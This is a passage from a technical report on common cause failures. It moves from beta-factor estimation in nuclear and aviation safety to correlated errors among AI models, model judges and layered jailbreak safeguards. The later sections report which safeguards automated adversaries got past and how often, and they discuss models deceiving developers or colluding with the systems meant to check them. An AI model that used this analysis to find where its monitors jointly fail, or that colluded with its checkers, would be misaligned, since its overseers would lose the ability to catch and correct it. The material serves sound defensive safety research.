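| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

This trend is good for safety but makes estimation harder. The laboratory already combines recent counts with a prior estimate based on a broader set of equipment, and the prior has more influence when there are fewer events. When the laboratory replaced one general prior with separate priors for each type of component, its final estimates for pumps and generators fell by 10 to 70 percent, although the records of those components had not changed.

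A beta factor estimated from one airline's records can be unstable. Eastern's RB211 engines had about 600 shutdowns in the 20 months before flight 855, judging by the airline's shutdown rate for 1982. A count of the chip-detector incidents up to then would have suggested a beta factor of zero. After the accident, three of about 600 failures had come from one shared cause, so the estimate would have been 0.005. Zero was certainly too low, but 0.005 is probably too high, because the accident is the reason for choosing this airline and period.

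### Estimates from checklists

A new design has no failure records, so engineers often estimate its beta factor by scoring its protection against shared causes. The method in IEC 61508 has about 40 yes-or-no questions about topics such as separation, diversity, maintenance procedures, training and environmental testing. As Rausand explains, each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a beta factor. The result is between 0.5 and 5 percent for logic units, such as computers, and between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and for final elements such as valves. The standard uses a separate beta factor for dangerous failures that automatic tests detect, because an early warning may let staff act before the other channels fail.

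An older method, by Humphreys, is easier to inspect because its weights are published. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a version with eight categories, each graded from A (poor) to E (ideal). Poor separation between channels adds 2,400 points, for example, and ideal separation adds 8. The analyst adds up the points and divides by 51,000 to get the beta factor, which ranges from 0.001 for a design with an E in every category to 0.3 for one with an A in every category.

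The method can never produce a beta factor below 0.001, because its designers chose the limits to match values in the literature. In the two-channel example, even a design with perfect grades would fail at about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, thirty times the limit of 10⁻⁹. No set of grades could support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour for two or three identical channels with the channel failure rate in that example.

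The rule for combining the grades is also a matter of judgment. If points are added, no single measure can reduce β by much. Perfect separation lowers it only from 0.30 to 0.25 if everything else is poor. Another method multiplies 19 scores between zero and one. Shorthill and colleagues show that this gives a β of 0.083 to a design with 18 nearly useless defences, each scored 0.99, and one good defence, scored 0.1. Neither rule can be right for every cause, because physical separation may be decisive against fire but worthless against a wrong maintenance instruction. Britain's nuclear industry uses a related points method that assumes a linear relationship, an assumption that Rausand notes is difficult to test because common cause failures are so rare.

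### Typical values

The table below applies several estimates to the two-channel example. The last row uses the airliner that R.G.W. Cherry & Associates described, which has three electrical generating channels. If shared causes account for every total electrical failure on that airliner, dividing the rate of total failures by the failure rate of one channel gives a beta factor between about 0.0003 and 0.0005.

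| Basis of the estimate | Beta factor | Both channels fail, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of failures according to Jones | 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| IEC 61508, sensors and final elements | 0.01 to 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| IEC 61508, logic units | 0.005 to 0.05 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Nuclear plants' motor-driven pumps | 0.02 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Airliner's electrical channels | 0.0003 to 0.0005 | about 10⁻⁸ |

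The estimates differ by a factor of more than 300, and the only one from aircraft service is by far the lowest. Applying Jones's figure of a tenth to the airliner's generators would have predicted total electrical failure on about one flight in 10,000, which is hundreds of times too often. The comparison is not quite fair, because the airliner's figure counts only losses of all three channels, and including shared causes that disabled two would raise it. A tenth still seems a poor default for aircraft. The IAEA suggests 0.1 only as a "presumably conservative" value for a first calculation to identify which groups of components deserve closer study.

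Even with the airliner's beta factor, the two-channel example would be at ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The conclusion that multiplication alone cannot justify 10⁻⁹ therefore doesn't depend on pessimistic nuclear data.

### Can a beta factor be borrowed?

Engineers without enough data of their own often take a beta factor from another industry or an older product. *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems* (Watson and Edwards, 1979) covers the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries and reports large differences between the common-mode failure rates of nuclear safety systems and aircraft systems. It describes these differences as generally explicable and useful for learning how to prevent such failures. If they result from differences in equipment and practice, it would be a mistake to use one industry's beta factor in another without adjusting for those differences.

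Beta is also a ratio, so it changes when the independent failure rate changes. Suppose a manufacturer uses better parts in the example's channels and cuts their independent failure rate from 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the parts don't affect shared causes, these still disable both channels at 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Each channel's total failure rate is now 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and β has risen from 0.1 to 0.53. An analyst who kept β at 0.1 would calculate a shared rate of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, less than a fifth of the correct figure, in effect assuming that the better parts also prevent shared causes such as maintenance errors.

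Rausand notes that when engineers remove a shared cause, lowering β while keeping λ constant raises the calculated independent failure rate, as though the prevented failures had become independent ones. The C-factor model, a variant of the beta-factor model, avoids this by expressing shared failures as a fraction of independent failures, so that removing a shared cause lowers the total. Analysts who use the beta factor can make the same correction by recalculating λ.

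### A parameter without a mechanism

Another objection is that a beta factor does not identify what will go wrong. An engineer who learns that β is 0.02 cannot tell from it whether to move a cable, rewrite a maintenance card or buy a different pump. Watson and Edwards found that design and maintenance errors were the predominant causes, which implies that β depends heavily on the organisations that design and maintain the equipment. A good score for physical separation is weak evidence of how well those organisations do their work.

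The nuclear industry has tried to answer this objection by calculating alpha factors for each group of causes. Ma and colleagues report the following for the motor-driven pumps.

| Cause of the failure | Fraction of events in which two pumps fail |
|---|---|
| All causes | 0.0107 |
| Design | 0.0152 |
| Human action | 0.0194 |
| Environment | 0.0347 |

If a pump fails because of heat, debris or vibration, the second pump is thus about three times as likely to be affected as after an average failure. Estimates by cause therefore give investigators a better basis for judging how serious an event was. But splitting the data by cause leaves fewer events in each group, and the resulting estimates mix different types of components. The database's categories also often don't match the mistake under investigation, so Ma and colleagues prefer estimates by component type for general use.

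### Leaving the term out sets beta to zero

These are good reasons to distrust any particular beta factor, but leaving the event for shared causes out of a fault tree with an AND gate is equivalent to assuming β = 0. Zero is the value with the least support, because none of the evidence above suggests that redundant channels in service never fail together.

A partial answer is that common mode analysis has already removed the shared causes that engineers know about. Past records include many causes that later designs avoid, so β for a careful new design may be well below the historical average. The falling number of events at nuclear plants is consistent with this. But the analysis would have to leave fewer than one shared failure in every 30,000 channel failures, and nobody can verify that from ordinary records. Even 300 channel failures with none shared would only show, with 95 percent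 confidence, that β is below 1 percent.

It is more defensible to calculate the largest beta factor that the safety claim allows than to choose one at the start. The analyst then judges whether the evidence for independence is strong enough to support that limit. The limit can be large for a system with reliable channels that must fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000, but not for two identical flight control channels that must meet a limit of 10⁻⁹. For those channels, the calculation shows how much the safety claim depends on engineering argument.

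The IAEA's advice on diversity also needs care, because analysts following it generally treat fully diverse components as not susceptible to common cause failure, which again sets β to zero. The agency does warn them to check for identical parts inside components that otherwise differ.

### Beta factors in aviation

Aircraft certification appears to make little use of beta factors. Manufacturers look for shared causes with the qualitative studies described earlier, and industry generally does not assign probabilities to common modes, as Lanzani and colleagues reported in 2024. The training course by R.G.W. Cherry & Associates also teaches analysts to find shared causes through zonal analysis, fault trees and part-by-part studies of failures, but does not add a term for the causes they miss.

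The no-single-failure rule is one explanation. In a fault tree with a beta factor, the shared cause is a minimal cut set with one member. If the top event is catastrophic, a manufacturer who entered βλ would be conceding that a single failure could cause it. The manufacturer has to argue instead that no such cause exists, or that the design contains its effects. Regulators also do not put numbers on development errors, which belong to the kind of cause that Watson and Edwards found predominant.

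A beta factor is also easier to accommodate when the target is less strict. With a beta factor of 0.1, two channels that each fail on one demand in 1,000 will both fail on about one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), which is the target for Sizewell B's protection system. A nuclear engineer can therefore make a realistic allowance for shared causes and still come close to the target. An aircraft manufacturer who made the same allowance would miss 10⁻⁹ by a factor of thousands. The rule against single failures is stricter than any beta factor, provided that analysts find the shared causes. If they miss one, the published probability doesn't allow for it.

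Other parts of aerospace do use these models:

- *Air traffic management.* *Quantitative Aspects of Common Cause Failures and Review of Commonly Applied Models* draws on a supplier's experience in a large European project. It recommends the beta factor as the most effective model for typical systems, because drawing every shared cause in a fault tree is cumbersome.
- *Launch vehicles.* Hark, Britton and colleagues at NASA calculated how the failure probability of a two-channel system changes with the independent failure rate and the beta factor. In Harden, in *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy?*, the same concern bears on whether another channel is worth its weight, space and cost.
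- *Aircraft research.* A Cranfield University thesis, *Development of safety and reliability prediction methodology for aircraft systems*, simulated aircraft with both independent and common cause failures. It compared its predictions with operating data on the engines of Boeing 767s flying extended operations.

These examples suggest that data and mathematics are not the main obstacle to using beta factors for aircraft. Beta factors don't address the certification question of whether a single cause can disable every channel at all.

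### Beta factors for software

Software is the hardest case for these models. Identical programs that receive the same input fail together every time, so their beta factor is 1. Separately written programs can have a lower beta factor. In the earlier example with hard inputs, two versions shared a tenth of their failures, which is equivalent to a beta factor of 0.1. Real channels often fall between these cases, since they may run the same program on slightly different inputs.

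IEC 61508 deals with software errors through qualitative measures to avoid or control them. Shorthill and colleagues instead tried to quantify them for digital control systems in nuclear plants, where operating data on software common cause failures are scarce. They adapted the eight-category points method. Because physical distance does not protect copies of a program, they replaced the category for separation with one for input similarity. They also gave more weight to diversity and human interaction, and widened the range of possible beta factors to 0.001–0.999.

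They also allowed a component to belong to several groups, each with its own beta factor. Suppose that channels A, B and C run the same program, but only A and B receive data from the same sensor. An analyst might assign β = 0.6 to causes that disable all three and β = 0.2 to causes that disable only A and B. The remaining 20 percent of A's failures are then independent. This method handles partial failures without a database. But the values are expert scores rather than measured frequencies, so they can add up to more than 100 percent. If the analyst assigned 0.8 and 0.5, for example, the shared failures would come to 130 percent of the total, and the analyst would have to scale them down.

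The wider range is realistic, since a method that could never exceed 0.3 would badly underestimate β for identical programs. However, the method's results have not been tested against actual software failures. A beta factor also gives only the shared fraction of failures, so the analyst still needs the probability that one program fails. For two copies of a program with β close to 1, the pair's failure probability is almost the same as that of one copy, and the difficulty is in estimating that probability.

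In fiscal year 2024 the NRC asked the Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating records could supply failure rates and common cause parameters for digital systems. Ma and colleagues distinguish two problems in that work. Redundant copies of a program can fail together, which a beta or alpha factor might describe. One digital unit can also disable several pieces of equipment it controls, perhaps in different systems. They recommend showing this second dependence explicitly in the fault tree. The laboratory had not finished the study when Ma and colleagues presented their paper in July 2026.

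## How often AI models and AI safeguards fail together

Two flight control computers fail together too rarely for tests to measure the rate. AI models make mistakes far more often, so researchers can give several of them the same few thousand items and count the joint errors. They have done this for general-purpose models, models used to judge other models' work and, in 2026, safeguard stacks, which are the sets of safeguards that developers place around an AI system and rely on together.

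### Three measures of joint failure

Suppose that models A and B answer the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and each gets 100 wrong.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 846 | 54 | 900 |
| A wrong | 54 | 46 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If their errors were independent, both models would be wrong on about 10 questions. Here they are both wrong on 46.

One measure is agreement when both models are wrong, the share of joint errors where they pick the same wrong answer. If A and B pick the same wrong answer on 30 of the 46 questions both get wrong, their agreement is 65 percent. If both picked at random among three wrong options, it would be 33 percent. This measures how similar the mistakes are, but it could be just as high if both models were wrong on only 10 questions.

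The phi coefficient, φ, measures how often the errors fall on the same questions. It is the ordinary correlation between two lists of errors, with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂,

φ = (P(both wrong) − p₁p₂) ÷ √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

which here is (0.046 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09 = 0.4. Independent errors give a φ of 0, and identical lists give 1. When the error rates differ, φ cannot reach 1. If one model is wrong on 1 percent of questions and the other on 50 percent, φ is at most 0.10, even if the better model never makes a mistake that the other avoids.

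For a panel of n models with an average φ between pairs, the effective number of independent votes is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

At φ = 0.4, two models count as 1.4 independent votes and nine count as 2.1. A panel of any size counts as at most 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) give a formula that relates φ to the beta factor. The formula gives A and B a beta factor of 0.43, which means that about 43 of each model's 100 errors come from a common cause. For an AI auditor from the same model family as the system it checks, they assume a beta factor of 0.90 rather than measuring it.

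### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards that publish each model's answers to individual questions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

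Models' wrong answers can easily match more often than random picks would, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, often because it was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions.

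Kim and colleagues also studied what makes two models agree on wrong answers. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed 2 percentage points more often, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company 7 and a shared architecture 8. Accuracy therefore mattered more than common origin on HELM and less on Hugging Face, but on both leaderboards, more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

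Two models on HELM, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models, so a user could have chosen them for diversity, expecting their errors to differ.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each 90 percent accurate will both be right on 81 percent of questions, so high raw agreement means little. Their measure is

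(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected value is for independent models of the same accuracy. They divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy.

When nine models judged the answers of 39 models, they also gave higher scores to those that made mistakes like their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for differences in accuracy. A judge may fail to mark an answer wrong if it would make the same mistake. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51 percent to 41.

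### Nine judges worth two votes

Developers often use a panel of models as judges, hoping that models from different companies will correct each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges voted on 1,000 items from each of four sets. In the first three sets, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people.

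| Task | Average φ | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same, with other sentences (SNLI) | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation fits better? (AlphaNLI) | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two responses is better? (RewardBench) | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

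On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Comparing the panel with its best single judge is somewhat unfair to the panel, because a user would need an answer key to know which judge was best. Comparing it with the prediction for independent errors avoids that problem.

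Choosing judges from different families helped very little. On MNLI, the two same-family pairs had a correlation (φ) of about 0.44, and pairs from different families averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their correlation.

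These judges are no longer the newest models. If the trend that Kim and Goel found has continued, newer models are more alike than these, but neither study tested them.

### Less correlation, but as many joint errors

A lower correlation between models' errors does not necessarily mean fewer joint errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models from five families assess whether fixed claims were true. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise truth. Between models of the same family, the correlation of errors was 0.36, and the two models jointly accepted 9.8 percent of the false claims. Between models of different families, the correlation fell to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only to 8.9 percent. With a second type of probe, the correlation was again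 lower between families, but joint acceptance was slightly higher, at 8.9 percent between families and 8.4 percent within them.

The formula for φ, rearranged, explains this:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The models were wrong on roughly a fifth of the claims. At an error rate of 20 percent and a φ of 0.3, two models with independent errors would both be wrong on 4 percent of claims, and correlation adds another 4.8 percent, so a modest change in φ has little effect. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that accuracy is the better guide when choosing a second model, which is sound at their error rates. At an error rate of 1 percent and the same φ, however, independent errors would coincide on 0.01 percent of claims and correlation adds 0.3 percent, so nearly all joint errors of reliable models come from the correlation.

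They also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. Each claim is paired with its opposite, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. On three of the datasets, between 8 and 37 percent of what two models jointly accepted in their text outputs was false, and the check could prove that at least 2 to 11 percent was. It cannot detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. For the same reason, it catches fewer errors in models that answer more consistently.

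### Seven safeguards around one model

Until 2026, researchers had measured dependence mainly between models that answer questions or grade answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured it between safeguards. They placed seven around Vicuna-7B, a small open model:

- two filters that look for unusual text in the prompt
- a separate guard model that classifies prompts and responses
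- two probes that read Vicuna's internal activity
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a method that runs altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote

Researchers tested each safeguard separately against an automated adversary, running the same 100 harmful requests three times and recording which ones succeeded. They also ran the adversary three times with no safeguard to see how similar the runs were.

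| Comparison | φ |
|---|---|
| Two runs with no safeguard | 0.564 to 0.658, average 0.620 |
| The fifteen pairs of safeguards without the guard model | 0.488 to 0.646 |
| The six pairs with the guard model | 0.014 to 0.110 |

A φ of around 0.6 between two safeguards is not strong evidence of a shared weakness, because two runs with no safeguard were just as similar, with an average φ of 0.620. Only five of the fifteen safeguard pairs exceeded that average, by at most 0.026, and the estimates were far too imprecise to detect such a difference. The safeguards clearly did not fail independently, but the experiment provides no evidence that any particular pair shared a weakness beyond those already present without safeguards.

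The guard model's low φ values are also easy to misread. It let through only about 3 percent of attempts, while the improbable-text filter let through 72 percent. At those rates, φ can't exceed about 0.11, and it was 0.110 for this pair, so almost every request that succeeded against the guard model also succeeded against the filter. The guard model improved the stack because it blocked more attempts, and φ is little help in judging whether its few failures differed from those of the other safeguards.

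Those figures compare requests, which the adversary could word differently for each safeguard. In a deployed stack, every safeguard receives the same prompt. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested all the safeguards on the same 800 prompts, φ ranged from 0.016 to 1.000. The two safeguards with a φ of 1 had blocked none of the prompts, so each left Vicuna's behaviour unchanged. Without the comparison to the unprotected model, an analyst might have mistaken two inactive safeguards for two that shared a weakness.

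The researchers then tested the safeguards in combination. Without the guard model, 57 percent of attempts succeeded against the other six. When the researchers had tested those six separately, only 47 percent of requests had succeeded against every one. Even an exact count of shared failures in separate tests therefore underestimated how often the combined safeguards failed, because safeguards that alter the prompt or the response can affect each other. The complete stack of seven let through about 2 percent, too few to compare with the prediction.

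Multiplying the six separate rates would have given about 14 percent. That product would be wrong even if the safeguards did not interact, because each rate includes Vicuna's own refusals. Multiplying counts those refusals six times, like a fault tree that counts one power supply as six. With no safeguard, 74 percent of attempts succeeded, so six safeguards that did nothing would each show 74 percent. Multiplying those rates would give 0.74⁶, or 16 percent, although the true figure would still be 74 percent.

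### Rules and model judges for agent actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before they happen. The test set had 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One safeguard was a list of 174 text-matching rules, and four others were language models acting as judges. Nobody adapted the actions to evade the safeguards, so the results describe overlap in errors that arises without deliberate evasion.

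The table compares Claude Haiku paired with Claude Opus and the rules paired with Claude Opus.

| Pair | Missed separately | Missed together if independent | Missed together | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 0.43 |
| Rules and one model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | −0.02 |

The rules were slightly less accurate than the second judge but left only a quarter as many dangerous actions undetected. The other pairs followed the same pattern. Across all six pairs of judges, the median φ was 0.34, or 0.43 if referring an action to a human counts as a miss. Between the rules and a judge, φ was close to zero whether or not referrals count as misses. A judge from another developer, DeepSeek, was about as correlated with the other judges as they were with one another.

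Yang converts joint misses into an equivalent number of independent safeguards:

ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(typical miss rate)

where the typical rate is the geometric mean of the separate rates. Haiku and Opus together are worth 1.3 safeguards, and the rules with Opus are worth 2.1. By the same formula, Kohli's nine judges on MNLI come to about 2.6, close to the 2.2 effective votes calculated from their correlations.

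The result for the rules needs some caution. Seven joint misses are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5 to 2.6 percent, and the rules failed Yang's planned statistical test for independence. Their developers had also tuned them on part of the test set. The rules missed 53 percent of one set of cloud-computing actions that they did not cover well. Every safeguard missed most of the dangerous commands collected by another team, and on those commands the rules and judges were only about halfway from complete dependence to independence.

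Improving the rules also made them look less independent. Adding a set of cloud rules cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth (counting referrals as misses), but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. On the cloud actions, the correlation (φ) between the rules' misses and each judge's rose, because a larger share of the rules' remaining misses were actions the judges also missed. A beta factor also rises when better parts remove only independent failures.

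### How much comes from difficulty

Items that are hard for every system cause joint errors even among systems with nothing in common, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for independently written programs. Three of these studies estimated how much of the dependence between errors is due to item difficulty.

| Study | Measure of difficulty | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine judges | Disagreement among 100 people | 7% to 14% of the accuracy lost to dependence on MNLI |
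| Yang, pairs of judges | Errors by the other safeguards | 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, pairs without the guard model | How often Vicuna complied with no safeguard | 71% of the average φ |

The shares measure different quantities, so they are not strictly comparable, but much of the disagreement probably comes from how each study measured difficulty. Kohli's measure would miss any item that people find easy but nearly every language model gets wrong. There is some sign of this in the data, where about half of the errors on items that all nine judges missed were contradictions that the human majority had not seen. Yang's estimate fell from 54 to 32 percent when the rules were added to the set used to score difficulty, because the rules' errors are a poor guide to what is hard for a language model. Yang concludes that the data cannot determine the share.

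When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how readily Vicuna complied with each request, the average φ fell by 71 percent, from 0.585 to 0.171. This fall is poor evidence that sharing a model doesn't matter, because Vicuna is also the model that all the safeguards protect. If Vicuna has a weakness for certain requests that other models don't share, those requests will count as easy, and the adjustment will remove part of the effect of the shared model along with the effect of difficulty.

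The remaining 0.171 does not show that the shared model causes the dependence. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected that it would, but conclude that their results can be explained without it. Other possible causes are the harmful requests, which all came from one benchmark, and the automated grader. The share explained by difficulty also fell to 48 percent with a second adversary and to 34 percent with a different protected model, Llama 2.

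### Traits passed between related models

Other experiments show that common origin can affect models in ways that difficulty cannot explain. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning, in which a trait passed between models that shared a base model, the trained model from which developers derive others. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

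1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it only to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard every output that contains anything but numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on what is left, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The questions here are not hard, and the numbers don't refer to cats. A safeguard trained on a related model's outputs might in principle pick up a blind spot in the same way, without anyone who read the training data noticing.

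It is much less clear how likely this is in practice. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained a small set of added weights, a common shortcut called LoRA, but disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on using the same system prompt to train and test the student. In one setting, the student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers with the training prompt and 13 percent with an empty prompt, compared with about 9 percent before training. The transferred traits were mostly harmless preferences, and neither set of experiments measured whether two safeguards missed the same inputs.

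### Separating difficulty from origin

If safeguards fail together only because some items are difficult, the failures of two safeguards built on the same base model should be no more correlated than those of two equally accurate safeguards built on different base models. If sharing a base model matters, the first pair's failures should be more correlated on the same items.

A suitable experiment would train the same safeguard several times on each of two base models, match the copies' error rates and run every copy on the same inputs. Suppose φ were 0.45 for pairs with the same base model and 0.40 for pairs with different ones. Hard inputs would affect both kinds of pair, so the gap of 0.05 would be the effect of the base model, and the experiment would not need to measure difficulty.

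Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used this kind of design to test whether judges favour models from their own family. They held the answers fixed and changed the judge. In all four families tested, judges from the same family preferred its answers more often than other judges did, by 3 to 8 percentage points. Simply counting how often judges prefer their own family's answers is misleading, because a strong family wins with every judge. In their data, that count had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers.

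The closest existing comparisons for errors show similar gaps. In Kohli's panel, φ for same-family pairs was 0.05 higher on MNLI and 0.11 higher on RewardBench, though there were only two such pairs. Gorbett and colleagues found gaps of 0.04 and 0.07 for their two types of probe after excluding families with a single model, but no clear gap between models of similar size. Most of the measured correlation is therefore shared across model families.

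That common part may not be due to difficulty. Developers train on much of the same public text, and some train on the outputs of rivals' models, so models from different families may share an origin too. The gap between same-family and cross-family pairs is therefore only a lower bound on the effect of shared origin. Separating the rest of that effect from difficulty would require models trained from scratch on different data, which none of these studies had.

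Alotaibi and Ahmed propose a test that is easier to run. If the protected model causes the remaining dependence between its safeguards, making that model better at refusing harmful requests should reduce the dependence, even with the safeguards unchanged. Their results with Llama 2, which refuses far more readily than Vicuna, provide a rough first check. The average φ was 0.585 for Vicuna and 0.285 for Llama 2, but after they allowed for difficulty, the values were about the same, at 0.171 and 0.187. This does not support the prediction, but it is only weak evidence against it, because few attempts (about 15 percent) succeeded against the unprotected Llama 2 and the researchers had to retrain the two probes for that model.

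## What the aviation method implies for stacked AI safeguards

AI safeguards often miss the same inputs, but developers still have good reason to use several, a strategy engineers call defence in depth. No single safeguard is close to perfect, and a second may stop some of what the first lets through. The strategy's value depends on how many of the first safeguard's failures the second catches.

### Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten

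Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the case for layering with a simple calculation. A single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a risk of 1 percent. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 are individually much worse, but if they fail independently and harm requires all ten to fail, the risk is

0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰

If their failures are perfectly correlated, the risk is still 0.1, and nine of the ten techniques add nothing.

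A beta factor of 0.1 falls between these extremes. A tenth of each technique's failures then come from a cause that defeats all ten, which happens with probability

0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻²

The independent failures add less than 10⁻¹⁰, so ten techniques with this beta factor are no better than two independent ones, or than the single technique that fails one time in a hundred. The probability of a shared failure could be as low as 10⁻¹⁰ only if no more than one failure in a billion had a shared cause.

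The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always defeats every safeguard, which may be too pessimistic. An alternative model lets attempts to get past the safeguards vary in difficulty. Each attempt has its own probability h of defeating any one safeguard, and for a given attempt the safeguards fail independently. If h has the probability density 9(1 − h)⁸, each safeguard still fails on a tenth of attempts, and any two fail together exactly as often as they would with a beta factor of 0.1.

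| Number of safeguards | Independent | One cause defeats them all (β = 0.1) | Difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻² | 1.8 × 10⁻² | 1.8 × 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Ghanem and Al-Bander likewise argue that, for panels of AI auditors, one can distinguish these two kinds of dependence with data on three or more auditors at a time, but not with data on pairs. Even in the more favourable case, all ten safeguards fail together about 100,000 times as often as the simple product predicts.

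### Which alignment techniques share failure modes

Dung and Mai then examined seven alignment techniques, which are methods of getting a model to behave as its developers intend. They looked for seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing:

- *Cost.* The technique is so expensive, or weakens the model so much, that developers won't use it.
- *Capability jumps.* Models become extremely capable, or improve suddenly.
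- *Deception.* Early in training, a model starts pretending to share its developers' aims.
- *Collusion.* AI systems that should check each other cooperate instead.
- *Emergent misalignment.* Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- *Hard evaluation.* Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- *Bad generalisation.* Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

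| Technique | How it works | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People rate outputs, and training rewards the ones they prefer | Capability jumps, deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI rates outputs using written principles | The same five, plus collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, plus collusion |
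| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter concepts in a model's internal activity | Deception, bad generalisation |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and the results train a stronger one | Cost, bad generalisation |
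| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; capability jumps and collusion are unclear |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest to add to current models, but using all three would leave all five of RLHF's failure modes uncovered. Debate and representation engineering are a better combination, since bad generalisation is the only failure mode they clearly share. Nobody has yet shown that debate can work as part of training a leading model.

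Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some entries in their table are debatable. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The table contains no probabilities, so it can't be used to estimate a beta factor. Two techniques with the same failure mode might still fail on different occasions.

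Several of these techniques also shape the same model during training. If RLHF and RLAIF both leave a model with a bad habit, there is no separate channel to take over the way a second hydraulic system would. Dung and Mai left out controls, such as monitoring, that work even when a model is badly aligned. They consider these controls promising additions for that reason, and developers already rely heavily on them.

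### What developers claim for their layers

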